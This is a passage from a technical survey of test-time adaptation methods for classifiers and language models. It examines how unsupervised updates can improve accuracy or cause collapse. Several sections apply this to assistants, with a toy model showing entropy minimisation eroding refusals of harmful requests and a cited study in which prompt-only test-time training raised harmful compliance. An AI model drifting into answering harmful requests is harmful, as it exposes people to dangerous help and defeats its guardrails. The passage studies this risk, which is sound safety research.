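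Raising a model's confidence in its predictions can improve its accuracy without telling it which answers are right. Suppose fog has weakened the features a classifier uses to recognise dogs. Some dogs are still clear enough for the model to lean towards "dog", and raising its confidence on them strengthens the channels that respond to dogs in fog. The model uses the same channels for every input, so it may now also recognise a dog that was too faint before. This only works if most of its initial predictions are right. Wang and colleagues found that on corrupted pictures, more confident predictions (those with lower entropy) were wrong less often.

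On ImageNet-C, Tent reduced the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the averages alone. However, much of the improvement comes from recomputing the averages. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the unadapted model's error was 40.8%. Recomputing the averages cut it to 17.3%, and lowering entropy as well reduced it by only three more points.

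Tent can also make a model less accurate. A classifier trained on photographed house numbers misread 18.2% of handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent reduced this to 10.0%. But a classifier trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%. Tent reinforces a model's existing predictions, which are mostly wrong when the model misclassifies most of its inputs. Tent also failed to improve accuracy on two test sets that other researchers had made by repeating the collection procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although classifiers make more errors on these sets than on the originals.

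### Leaving out doubtful inputs

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, found that adapting on the least confident predictions, those with the highest entropy, could hurt accuracy. Their method, EATA, skips every input whose prediction entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum and gives more weight to the most confident of the rest. It also skips inputs whose predictions closely resemble the running average of recent ones, because adapting on them would be redundant.

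On pictures with severe Gaussian noise, the entropy filter cut the error from Tent's 71.6% to 65.7%, and the second filter cut it to 65.0%. Together, the filters reduced the number of pictures used for updates from 50,000 to 19,121. The gap between Tent and EATA was larger when all 15 types of severe corruption arrived mixed together. The unadapted model classified 18.0% of those pictures correctly, Tent 2.3% and EATA 26.6%.

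EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the source model:

> penalty = Σ ω (θ − θ₀)²

Here θ₀ is a parameter's original value, θ is its current value, and ω measures how strongly the source model's predictions on ordinary inputs depend on that parameter. Niu and colleagues estimate ω from a small set of unlabelled ordinary pictures (500 are enough), using the source model's own predictions as labels. In their tests, the penalty preserved accuracy on ordinary pictures while barely reducing accuracy on corrupted ones. For an assistant, one could estimate ω from stored harmful requests that the source model refuses. The penalty would then protect the parameters those refusals depend on, but it would protect refusal only on requests like the stored ones.

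Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, studied why Tent fails. One cause was batch normalisation, because batches that are very small, mixed or dominated by a few classes give misleading averages. Networks that normalise each input separately, as most language models do, were more stable, but under severe corruption they too could end up giving the same answer for every image. As this happened, the gradient suddenly grew, then shrank to almost zero.

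Their method, SAR, uses the same entropy cut-off as EATA and then looks for parameter settings where the entropy would stay low even if the parameters moved a little:

> minimise over θ: the maximum of H(θ + ε) over all moves ε no longer than ρ

To approximate this, SAR takes a trial step of length ρ in the direction that raises entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original position. This moves the model toward a flat region, where a single bad update changes its predictions less. SAR also restores the original scales and shifts if the running average of the entropy falls low enough to suggest collapse. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with penalties on the model's internal features, which are also meant to prevent collapse.

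A flat region of the loss surface protects the model against occasional large errors, but much less against many small updates that all push it in the same wrong direction. This is a problem even before these methods begin to fail over long runs.

### Rewarding agreement between altered copies

*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) adapts the model to one input at a time. It makes altered copies of a picture, for example by changing its contrast or rotating it slightly, and averages the model's predicted probabilities over the copies. It then takes one gradient step on all the weights to lower the entropy of that average, and classifies the original picture. The adaptation is episodic because MEMO handles each picture independently.

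Lowering the entropy of the average prediction is different from lowering the average entropy of the predictions. Suppose a model is 99% sure that one copy of an image shows a dog and 99% sure that another shows a cat. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, so a method that averaged the two entropies would have little to reduce. The average prediction is 50% dog and 50% cat, with an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two classes. MEMO can therefore reduce its loss only by bringing the two predictions closer together.

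Averaging the model's predictions over the original input and its copies can sometimes overturn the model's first answer. If the model gives "dog" 40% on the original but 80% on each of three copies, the average over all four is 70%, and the update pushes the model towards "dog". If the model makes the same mistake on the copies as on the original, the update reinforces it.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy gains of 1 to 8 percentage points over the unadapted models. But discarding each update limits the gains. In the EATA experiments with severe Gaussian noise, the unadapted model's error was 97.8%. MEMO reduced it to 92.5%, and continual Tent to 71.6%. When Tent reset the model after each batch, its error was 85.4%, slightly worse than with new averages alone. Most of Tent's gain from confidence on such pictures therefore depends on keeping earlier updates, which also makes the method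 risky.

### Lowering confidence in likely mistakes

Skipping a doubtful prediction doesn't reduce the model's confidence in it. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), a follow-up to EATA, therefore uses a loss that lowers entropy on some inputs and raises it on others, so that the model's confidence better matches its accuracy. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds its method, DualTTA, around the same idea.

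DualTTA tests each prediction with two altered versions of the picture. One cuts the picture into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the object's shape but keeps its textures. The other changes the mean and spread of the activations in an early layer, which alters colour and contrast but leaves the object intact. If the probability of the predicted class drops sharply when the object is destroyed but stays about the same when only the style changes, DualTTA treats the prediction as likely correct and lowers its entropy. If the reverse happens, the model was probably relying on something superficial, and DualTTA raises the entropy.

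In a test on 50,000 noisy images, 71% of the predictions that DualTTA marked as likely correct were correct, and 82% of those it marked as likely incorrect were wrong. This is better than using confidence alone, but 29% of the predictions it reinforces are still wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for each combination of object and background. On Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates the type of bird, Tent raised average accuracy from 81.81% to 83.63% but lowered accuracy in the worst group from 62.90% to 54.99%. On a set of coloured digits, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 20.14% to 8.99%. DualTTA raised worst-group accuracy to 72.53% on Waterbirds and 68.82% on the digits.

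An operator who saw only the average on Waterbirds would have counted Tent's update as an improvement. Anyone adapting an assistant this way could make the same mistake, because harmful requests are also a small group with its own failure pattern.

Better sorting probably explains more of DualTTA's success than raising entropy does. DualTTA averaged 82.12% accuracy on the coloured digits, and 80.65% without the entropy-raising part. DeYO, an earlier method that uses only the shuffling test, averaged 77.98%. DualTTA did worse than EATA on corrupted pictures with one network, averaging 41.83% to EATA's 45.38%.

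### Which shifts suit which method

These papers are hard to compare because each uses its own settings. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 20 methods in one codebase for *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* The CLIP model classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. The table gives CLIP's average accuracy, in per cent, on corrupted pictures, natural shifts such as sketches and unusual photographs, and specialised tasks such as telling aircraft models apart.

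| Method | Corruptions | Natural shifts | Specialised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unadapted CLIP | 25.51 | 57.20 | 63.76 |
| Tent | 26.94 | 57.55 | 64.29 |
| SAR | 31.62 | 57.47 | 63.93 |
| DeYO | 34.98 | 57.86 | 64.33 |
| TPS | 27.43 | 63.01 | 65.17 |
| OnZeta | 29.38 | 59.86 | 69.39 |

Tent, SAR and DeYO all update normalisation layers. They help with corruptions, especially when they select their inputs, but gain less than one point on natural shifts and specialised tasks. Huang and colleagues argue that this is because noise and blur change the low-level statistics that normalisation layers control, whereas a sketch of a dog differs from a photograph in more abstract ways. TPS, which adjusts the stored vector for each class name, did best on natural shifts. OnZeta, which leaves CLIP's weights fixed and estimates the class proportions from past predictions, did best on specialised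 tasks.

The same update can help one network and damage another. BATCLIP, which adapts normalisation layers for both images and text, raised the accuracy of CLIP's transformer version on corrupted images from 25.51% to 30.91%. It lowered the accuracy of an older convolutional version from 11.26% to 3.20% on corrupted images and from 58.15% to 36.36% on ordinary ImageNet images.

Huang and colleagues also found that selecting good evidence matters at least as much as updating more. TPT, which adjusts the wording of CLIP's prompt by lowering entropy over altered copies of an image, improved from 52.0% to 56.1% on one dataset when it took 20 steps instead of one, but this took about 15 times as much computing time. Discarding the copies with the least confident predictions improved it by roughly 3 points without the extra computing time. ZERO skips the update and takes a vote among the most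 confident predictions. It reached 60.93% on natural shifts, compared with TPT's 59.91%, but did worse than unadapted CLIP on corrupted images. This trade-off is attractive for a safety component because voting does not change the model.

The study also supports the basic assumption, since the average entropy of a batch had a correlation of −0.929 with its accuracy. Entropy is therefore a good guide to which batches CLIP is less accurate on, but not necessarily to which answers within a batch are wrong.

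### A model that either refuses or answers

The effect on an assistant is easiest to see with only two possible responses. Let z be a refusal logit, so that the model refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It leans towards refusing when z is positive and towards answering when z is negative. The entropy is

> H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The slope of H with respect to p is −ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals −z, and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives a slope of −z p(1 − p), so a descent step of size η changes the logit to

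> z + η z p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the change has the same sign as z. With a step size of 1, a request with z = 0.5 moves to 0.62, and one with z = −0.5 moves to −0.62. The update makes the model more confident in whichever response it already favors, regardless of whether the request is harmful. The change is zero at z = 0, largest when the model is about 82% sure, and small again when it is nearly certain.

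In a real model, many requests share the same parameters. Suppose that one bias is added to every logit, and that a batch contains four benign requests at z = −2 and one harmful request at z = 0.5. The model would currently give the right response to all five. Each benign request contributes −2 × 0.119 × 0.881 ≈ −0.21 to the update, and the harmful one contributes 0.5 × 0.622 × 0.378 ≈ +0.12. With a step size of 1, the bias changes by their average, about −0.14, and the harmful request falls to about 0.36. Repeating the step on the same batch gives:

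| Steps taken | Benign logits | Harmful logit | Chance of refusing the harmful request | Average entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2.00 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.42 |
| 1 | −2.14 | 0.36 | 59% | 0.40 |
| 2 | −2.29 | 0.21 | 55% | 0.38 |
| 3 | −2.43 | 0.07 | 52% | 0.36 |
| 4 | −2.57 | −0.07 | 48% | 0.34 |

At the fourth step, the model switches from refusing the harmful request to complying with it, and from then on that request also pushes the bias down. Average entropy has fallen at every step, and over-refusal, the chance of refusing a benign request, has dropped from 12% to 7%. With 99 benign requests for each harmful one, the switch comes at the third step.

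The numbers in this example are invented. Tent changes many scales and shifts, so a real model might become more confident about benign requests without becoming more willing to answer harmful ones. But the example shows that lowering entropy does nothing in itself to prevent the model from becoming more willing to answer harmful requests.

An entropy filter does not necessarily prevent the slide towards compliance. EATA's cut-off for two responses would be 0.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.28, and all five requests start above it, so the filter would exclude them all and the model would not update. If the benign requests were instead at −3, with an entropy of 0.19, they would pass the filter. The harmful request, with an entropy of 0.66, would not, although it is the only one pushing the model towards refusal. If the update averages over the remaining requests, the bias falls by 0.14 in the first step, compared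 with 0.08 if the harmful request had been included. EATA's rule against repetitive inputs would probably slow the slide, since the benign requests are all similar.

Adapting to each request separately and then undoing the change avoids this drag. The harmful request at 0.5 would simply move to 0.62.

### A safety evaluator for camera-driven cars

One-at-a-time adaptation has helped a safety component, although one that judges images. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) studies vehicles and other systems that a neural network steers using camera images. A forecasting model predicts the camera image some steps ahead, and an evaluator classifies the predicted image as safe or unsafe. For a simulated racing car, safe means on the track.

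The evaluator was trained on real camera images, but forecast images contain distortions that real ones do not. Mao and colleagues therefore applied MEMO to the evaluator, using seven kinds of change to make the altered copies, such as contrast adjustment, small rotations and shifts. They tested this on 500 strongly distorted forecasts that people had labelled. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and the best possible score is 100.

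| System | F1 without → with MEMO | Unsafe images judged safe, without → with MEMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated racing car | 63.94 → 81.65 | 52.78% → 7.07% |
| Simulated pole balanced on a cart | 67.21 → 76.52 | 21.51% → 16.72% |
| Physical model car | 93.03 → 94.14 | 18.25% → 9.15% |

For the racing car, adaptation cut the share of unsafe situations the evaluator missed from more than half to about one in fourteen, with no new labels. The gains on the other two systems were smaller. The evaluator also did slightly worse on normal images, where the share of unsafe images judged safe rose from 0.42% to 0.62% for the racing car and from 0.53% to 1.34% for the pole.

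The conditions favoured MEMO because changing an image's contrast doesn't change whether the car is on the track, so most of the altered copies have the same right answer. The evaluator had also already learned the distinction that the distortion hid. Mao and colleagues note that MEMO addresses only these visual distortions. For manoeuvres unlike those in the training data, they use a separate method that puts error bounds on the predicted chance of safety.

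### Where this could help an assistant

By analogy, this approach is best suited to inputs that are degraded but keep their meaning, such as a dim photograph, a poor scan or a noisy voice recording. A guardrail that usually favors the correct answer on such inputs could become more reliable if it were adapted to give the same prediction across several cleaned-up or altered copies of each one.

For harmful requests in low-resource languages, lowering entropy on each request separately would probably reinforce the wrong response more often than the right one, because the models that Aziz and colleagues tested answered more than half of these requests. The models may still represent the harm internally, but the entropy of the output does not measure this.

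Minimizing entropy on a single input cannot correct a confident mistake, because each step makes the model more confident in the answer it already prefers. If a model is 98% sure that it should answer a harmful request (a refusal logit of z = −4), a step of size 1 moves the logit to −4.07. Only updates from other inputs, or from altered copies of the request that the model judges differently, can move it back, and the copies don't help if the model makes the same error on all of them. For example, if a pharmacy chain starts allowing dosage questions, its assistant may keep refusing them with near certainty, and the entropy will be as low as it was when refusing was right.

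## Error accumulation and collapse over long streams

Continual adaptation keeps every update, including the bad ones, so a method can improve a model for a few hundred batches and ruin it after several thousand. On a single pass through CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, Tent cuts a classifier's error from 43.5% to 20.7%. Maharana and colleagues report that without a reset, Tent's error can exceed 50% after ten passes, which is worse than not adapting.

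Here, "collapse" means the end state in which a model gives almost every input the same answer or one of a few answers. Many papers use the word more broadly, calling a model "collapsed" once its accuracy falls below that of the source model. All the experiments below are on image classifiers.

### Streams long enough to show the failure

Early tests were too short to reveal the problem. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test. Each image has two corruptions, one slowly fading while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. The mixture is tuned to keep an unadapted model's accuracy level, so a long decline has to come from adaptation rather than harder images. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the older, shorter stream and on the long streams of medium difficulty.

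| Method | Short stream | Long stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unadapted model | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| New normalisation averages only | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

RDumb is EATA without the penalty for moving away from the source model, and it simply restores the original weights every 1,000 batches.

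EATA did better without its penalty on the short stream, but that version's accuracy eventually fell to about 1%. Without the penalty, accuracy on a new corruption peaked after only about 200 batches (12,500 images) and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Of the seven earlier methods that update weights, only EATA with the penalty stayed more accurate than the unadapted model on the long streams. It lost this advantage with a vision transformer, scoring 38.5% against 42.0% for the unadapted model, and strengthening the penalty didn't close the gap.

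### A two-class model of collapse

The methods that fail this way all learn from their own predictions. If a classifier mistakes a few horses for deer, the update makes "deer" more likely for pictures with those features, so the classifier mislabels more horses in the next batch. It also becomes more confident in these errors, so a filter that removes low-confidence predictions lets more of them through.

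Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, reduced this loop to a model simple enough to solve. Each input is a single number. Inputs of class 0 scatter around a mean of 0 and inputs of class 1 around a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier stores an estimate of each mean, starting from the true values, and gives each input the label of the nearer estimate. Then it updates the estimates. For class 0 the rule is

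> new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × average of the inputs just labelled 0

where α is the update rate. To imitate a difficult stream, Hoang and colleagues deliberately mislabel some class 1 inputs as 0. Let ε be the share of class 1 inputs among those labelled 0. If mistakes run only in this direction, then

> share of inputs labelled 0 = p₀ / (1 − ε)
>
> average of inputs labelled 0 = (1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁

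where p₀ is the true share of class 0, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the true means. With equally common classes, this gives:

| ε | Inputs labelled 0 | Where the class 0 estimate settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.0 |

A constant error rate does limited damage. If ε stays at 0.1, the estimate drifts to 0.2 and stops there. For it to keep moving towards class 1, Hoang and colleagues show that

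> ε > 1 − d / |μ₀ − μ₁|

where d is the distance still left between the estimate and μ₁. When the estimate has reached 0.2, d is 1.8, so ε has to exceed 0.1. At 0.6 it has to exceed 0.3. Collapse therefore needs an error rate that keeps rising.

The loop can supply one, because the estimates determine the labels. The dividing line lies halfway between the two estimates, so if the class 0 estimate moves from 0 to 0.4, the line moves from 1 to 1.2, and the share of class 1 inputs on the wrong side rises from 16% to 21%. Those extra mistakes pull the estimate further. The process ends when ε equals the true share of class 1. Every input then gets the label 0, and the class 0 estimate equals the mean of the whole stream. In a simulation with 6,000 inputs, batches of 10 and α = 0.05, flipping 10% of the correct class 1 labels at each step was enough to merge the classes. Without the flips, the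 classifier stayed accurate.

The update rate α mostly affects how fast the estimate moves. Halving α halves each step, but for a given ε the estimate still moves toward the same value. Classes that are closer together start with more mistakes. If the mean of class 1 were 1 instead of 2, 31% of its inputs would be misclassified at the start.

Real classifiers follow a similar pattern. After 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, one collapsed model classified nearly every animal as a deer and vehicles as airplanes. Classes with similar features in the source model were the most likely to merge, so an operator could partly predict which distinctions the model would lose first.

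### Why the early gains reverse

Wrong labels are not always harmful at first. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) took a set of noisy pictures, removed the 45% that the classifier had initially got right, and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate pictures still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when Tent had the full set. So Tent can tolerate many more wrong predictions than the usual argument for it suggests.

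Their explanation is that Tent pulls the features of the test images, as computed just before the network's final decision, into tighter groups. Early on, these groups stay close to where the training images of each class lie, so the final layer, which Tent does not change, classifies them better. Later the groups drift away from the training data and the final layer misclassifies them.

Press and colleagues tracked this over 50,000 updates on three families of corrupted images. The groups became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. During the decline, the further the groups had moved from the training data, the more accuracy the model had lost (correlation −0.79). Tent's loss contains no term for that distance, so the loss can keep improving long after the model starts to get worse.

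### What speeds up the damage

#### Correlated inputs

Test pictures in most experiments arrive well mixed, but a real camera sees the same few things for minutes at a time. Hoang and colleagues imitated this with batches dominated by a few classes, and sent the model through the same 15 corruptions 20 times. On CIFAR-10-C, EATA's error was 81.6% on the very first pass. Maharana and colleagues list 17.8% for one pass with mixed classes, though other settings may differ too. On ImageNet-C the decline took longer. The table gives error in per cent, so lower is better:

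| Method | Pass 1 | Pass 5 | Pass 10 | Pass 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unadapted model | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| EATA | 60.4 | 79.1 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| RoTTA | 68.3 | 68.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 63.6 | 69.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| RDumb | 72.2 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| PeTTA | 65.3 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

RoTTA was designed for correlated streams and trains on a memory of examples balanced across classes. It improved until the third pass. TRIBE, which also uses the source model, was still slightly better than no adaptation at pass 10, but its error was 96.5% at pass 12. PeTTA is Hoang and colleagues' own method.

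#### Small batches and rare classes

Small batches give noisier averages and require more updates for the same number of images. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) ran CoTTA through ImageNet-C 20 times. It reached 52.8% accuracy with batches of 64, the best of any method they tried, but 3.8% with batches of 10. But EATA did better with the smaller batches on CIFAR-10-C.

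*In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) reports that Tent's results varied a good deal between batch sizes of 1 and 16, even on a network that normalises each input separately. The results varied much less at batch sizes above 16.

Class imbalance causes a milder version of the correlation problem. If a class makes up 1% of a well-mixed stream, 53% of batches of 64 and 90% of batches of 10 contain no example of it. Most updates then include nothing that would help preserve the model's ability to recognize that class.

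#### Settings nobody can check

The step size matters as much as the two-class model suggests. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied CoTTA's by ten, its accuracy fell from 52.8% to 4.1%. Operators normally choose this setting using labelled validation data, which is missing here. Hoang and colleagues cite TTAB, the benchmark from *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), on how hard tuning is without such data. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared several ways of choosing settings without target labels. Some were fairly reliable, but with larger batches they still did much worse than choosing with labels, and the ranking of the adaptation methods could change depending on how the settings were chosen.

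### Averaged teachers and random restoration

CoTTA (2022) popularised the most common defence. It keeps two copies of the model. The student trains to match the teacher's predictions, and the teacher follows the student slowly:

> new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

In CoTTA, one bad update to the student hardly affects the teacher. When the source model is unsure of an input, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of that input. Each step then returns a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values. The method roughly doubles memory use and requires computing the extra predictions.

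Averaging delays the feedback loop but doesn't stop it. Sójka and colleagues write the teacher as a weighted sum of the source model and all past students. The source model's weight after n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000 steps (320,000 images in batches of 64). By then, the teacher consists almost entirely of students that learned from earlier versions of the teacher.

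Random restoration returns each weight to its original value about once every 1,000 steps. This ought to help, but the other weights stay where they are, and the next updates can push the restored ones back. Results on several streams contradict Maharana and colleagues, who describe CoTTA as stable over long runs because of this mechanism. With batches of 64, CoTTA scored below the source model on the 7.5-million-image streams, both in *RDumb* and when Sójka and colleagues repeated the test, though it scored slightly higher than the source model with batches of 10 (17.3% against 16.8%). On the class-correlated version of CIFAR-10-C, its error was above 80% from the first pass.

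Sójka and colleagues' remedy is to freeze the teacher's weights. The student can still learn from a frozen teacher because the two receive differently altered copies of each image. The teacher still makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't compound. With only CoTTA's training loss, accuracy over 20 passes of ImageNet-C was 7.9% with an averaged teacher and 31.3% with a frozen one, compared with 18.0% for the source model. Across four complete methods on long streams, the averaged-teacher versions ended at least one point below the source model in 21 of 40 tests, and the frozen-teacher versions did so in three.

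A frozen teacher also limits how much the student can improve. In the run where ordinary CoTTA reached 52.8%, the version with a frozen teacher reached only 35.4%. But the averaged teacher's advantage might not last. An averaged teacher that updated even more slowly did better than the frozen one over 20 passes but much worse over 100.

### Anchoring to the source model

EATA uses a penalty of fixed strength to keep important parameters near their original values, whereas PeTTA varies the strength of its penalty for moving away from the original weights. PeTTA records the average features of the inputs assigned to each class and measures how far they have moved from the source model's. As that distance grows, it strengthens the penalty and slows the teacher's updates. It also trains the model to match the source model's predictions on each new batch.

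Most of the improvement seems to come from matching the source model's predictions. On class-correlated ImageNet-C, average error over the 20 passes was 93.4% with no anchoring and about 93% with a constant pull on the weights. Matching predictions without any pull lowered it to 68.1%, and the full method lowered it to 60.5%. This makes sense if many small weight changes can add up to a large change in behaviour while barely increasing a penalty on the weights.

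PeTTA needs a memory of recent inputs and a sample of data like the training set. Its stability is also disputed. Hoang and colleagues report an error of 64% on the continuously changing corruptions from *RDumb*, compared with 83% for the source model. Sójka and colleagues ran it on the same benchmark and found an error of 86.6%, higher than the source model's 83.2%. The reason for the disagreement is unclear.

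### Objectives that rule out collapse

A model can minimise entropy by giving every input the same confident answer, so some methods change the objective. SLR, a 2021 method, adds a reward for using all the classes evenly. This wasn't enough on the long streams in *RDumb*. SLR's accuracy averaged 11.0% across the three difficulty levels of those streams and the short tests, against 20.5% for the unadapted model.

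COME (2024) lets the model assign part of its belief to "uncertain", so it can lower its entropy without favouring any class. ZeroSiam (2025) compares two versions of the prediction, only one of which passes through a small trainable layer, and penalises the difference. This asymmetry is meant to prevent the model from reducing its loss by giving every input the same answer.

Preventing a model from giving a constant answer doesn't make its answers correct, since it can use every class and still confuse horses with deer. Rewarding it for using each class equally often would be harmful in an assistant that either refuses or answers. If 1% of requests are harmful, the reward would push the assistant towards refusing half of all requests.

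### Resetting

A reset is the only one of these defences that removes accumulated error completely, but it also removes all useful adaptation. This loss is small when the model adapts quickly. In a tuning experiment for RDumb, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. The model reaches its peak in about 200 batches, so it spends most of each 1,000-batch period near its best.

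This simple approach still performs well. In Sójka and colleagues' 2026 comparison on five long benchmarks, RDumb had the highest average accuracy with batches of 64, at 53.3%, followed by EATA at 50.5% and the best frozen-teacher method at 50.4%. With batches of 10, that frozen-teacher method outperformed RDumb, 48.8% to 46.2%.

Resets work less well when the model needs longer to learn something useful. On the class-correlated version of ImageNet-C, RDumb's error stayed near 73% while PeTTA's settled around 60%. Resets also don't help if the first few updates are already harmful. On the hardest streams in *RDumb*, one transformer's accuracy was 8.0% with adaptation and resets and 9.3% with neither. A fixed schedule also resets the model whether or not anything has gone wrong, while an alarm could in principle trigger a reset only when something has.

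### Losing one answer while the average holds

Partial drift is easier to overlook than full collapse, because average accuracy can hold steady or even rise while the model stops giving one rare answer. Hoang and colleagues' formal definition of collapse covers this case, because a model meets the definition as soon as it stops predicting even one class that still occurs in the stream.

The closest evidence comes from Sójka and colleagues, who counted the pictures that the source model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. For CoTTA, this count rose with every pass, even where its overall accuracy was the best in the comparison. The count stayed level when the teacher was frozen. Similarly, Tent raised average accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered accuracy on the worst group. Neither experiment followed a single rare class through a long stream.

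Refusal is rare in ordinary traffic, so an assistant that adapted continually might lose it in this way. This is an inference from image classifiers, and these experiments did not measure it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the source model refuses 90 of them along with 2% of the legitimate ones. It responds correctly to 97.9% of all requests. If it drifts until it refuses only 20 harmful requests and 0.5% of legitimate ones, it responds correctly to 98.7% of all requests, even though the share of harmful requests it answers has risen from 10% to 80%.

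In the two-class model, collapse would produce few visible signs. If class 1 represents requests that the model should refuse and makes up 1% of the stream, collapse is complete when ε reaches 0.01. A reviewer who sampled the answered requests would find that 99 in 100 deserved an answer. The estimate for ordinary requests would have moved only from 0 to 0.02. PeTTA's measure of drift might not detect the loss either, because it averages only over the classes that the model predicts in the current batch, which would no longer include class 1.

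However, the small shift also weakens the inference, because moving the estimate by 0.02 barely moves the dividing line. In this model, the loop alone would therefore not eliminate such a rare class. That would require parameters shared by harmful and ordinary requests, as in the earlier example where confident answers to benign requests lowered a common bias. How strongly refusals and ordinary answers are coupled in this way in a real language model is an empirical question.

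If the coupling is strong, some of the defences above would transfer better than others. A frozen teacher would keep demonstrating the source model's refusals, but in Yoruba it would also demonstrate that model's failures to refuse. A class-balanced memory could retain rare harmful requests between their appearances, but without labels it has to sort inputs by the model's own predictions. It would therefore store a harmful request that the model has started to answer as an ordinary one, which would then train the model to answer the next harmful request.

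## Training a language model on its prompts and its majority answers

Methods built for classifiers do not transfer easily to language models, because a written answer is a long series of choices rather than one class. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, tried Tent on Llama 3 8B. On geography questions, the overlap between the model's answers and reference answers, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.245 to 0.078. Researchers have therefore developed other label-free signals for language models, including the text of the incoming prompts and the answer the model gives most often. Neither signal measures harm, but both can change how often a model refuses. Most of the language models studied in this section are small.

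### Learning to predict the prompt

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Hu and colleagues' method, TLM, continues this training on the prompts that arrive in use. It lowers their perplexity:

> P(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens in the prompt x, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to pick each token from 20 equally likely ones.

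TLM handles each prompt in four steps:

1. Compute the prompt's perplexity.
2. Skip the prompt if its perplexity is about 20 or lower. Otherwise, give it a weight proportional to its perplexity.
3. Compute how the weighted perplexity depends on a small add-on module, which at first has no effect on the model.
4. Move the module's weights a small step in the direction that lowers the perplexity.

The filter skips prompts the model already predicts well. Hu and colleagues found that training on them helps the model little and can even make it worse. EATA's filter does the opposite, skipping the inputs the model is least sure about.

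Training a model to predict a question can improve its answer because the same parameters produce both. This requires that the gradients for the two don't oppose each other, which was true in 98.75% of the batches that Hu and colleagues checked. When Llama 3 8B trained on all the test questions before answering them, its score rose from 0.245 to 0.321 in geography and from 0.127 to 0.237 in medicine. An online version, which answers questions as they arrive and updates after every 100, scored 0.279 in geography and 0.134 in medicine.

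None of the ten datasets in TLM's benchmark tests refusals. TLM's loss treats a harmful request like any other text and contains nothing about how to reply. Prompts in Yoruba would probably have high perplexity, so TLM would weight them heavily. A model that understood Yoruba better might recognise more harmful requests, but greater fluency could also make its harmful answers more usable.

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) adapted models on the prompt alone, with no harmful training data. The average share of harmful requests that models answered at least once in ten tries rose from 4% to 17%, although the largest models were barely affected. They reset the weights after each request, so accumulated errors can't explain the increase. One possible explanation is that predicting prompts resumes pretraining, which came before the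 model learned to refuse.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, trains a model on its own majority answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, apply it to questions with short final answers, mostly in mathematics. For each question, the method does the following:

1. Sample 64 answers from the model, with some randomness.
2. Extract the final result from each and take the most common one as the label.
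3. Give every answer that matches the label a reward of 1, and every other answer a reward of 0.
4. Update the weights on 32 of the answers, so that those with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model trained on the problems for 80 rounds without seeing the correct answers, and was then tested on the same problems. A model's majority answers improve as it trains, so it can end up more accurate than its initial vote. On AMC, an easier competition set, a model with 1.5 billion parameters finished with an average accuracy more than 20 points above that of its initial majority answers.

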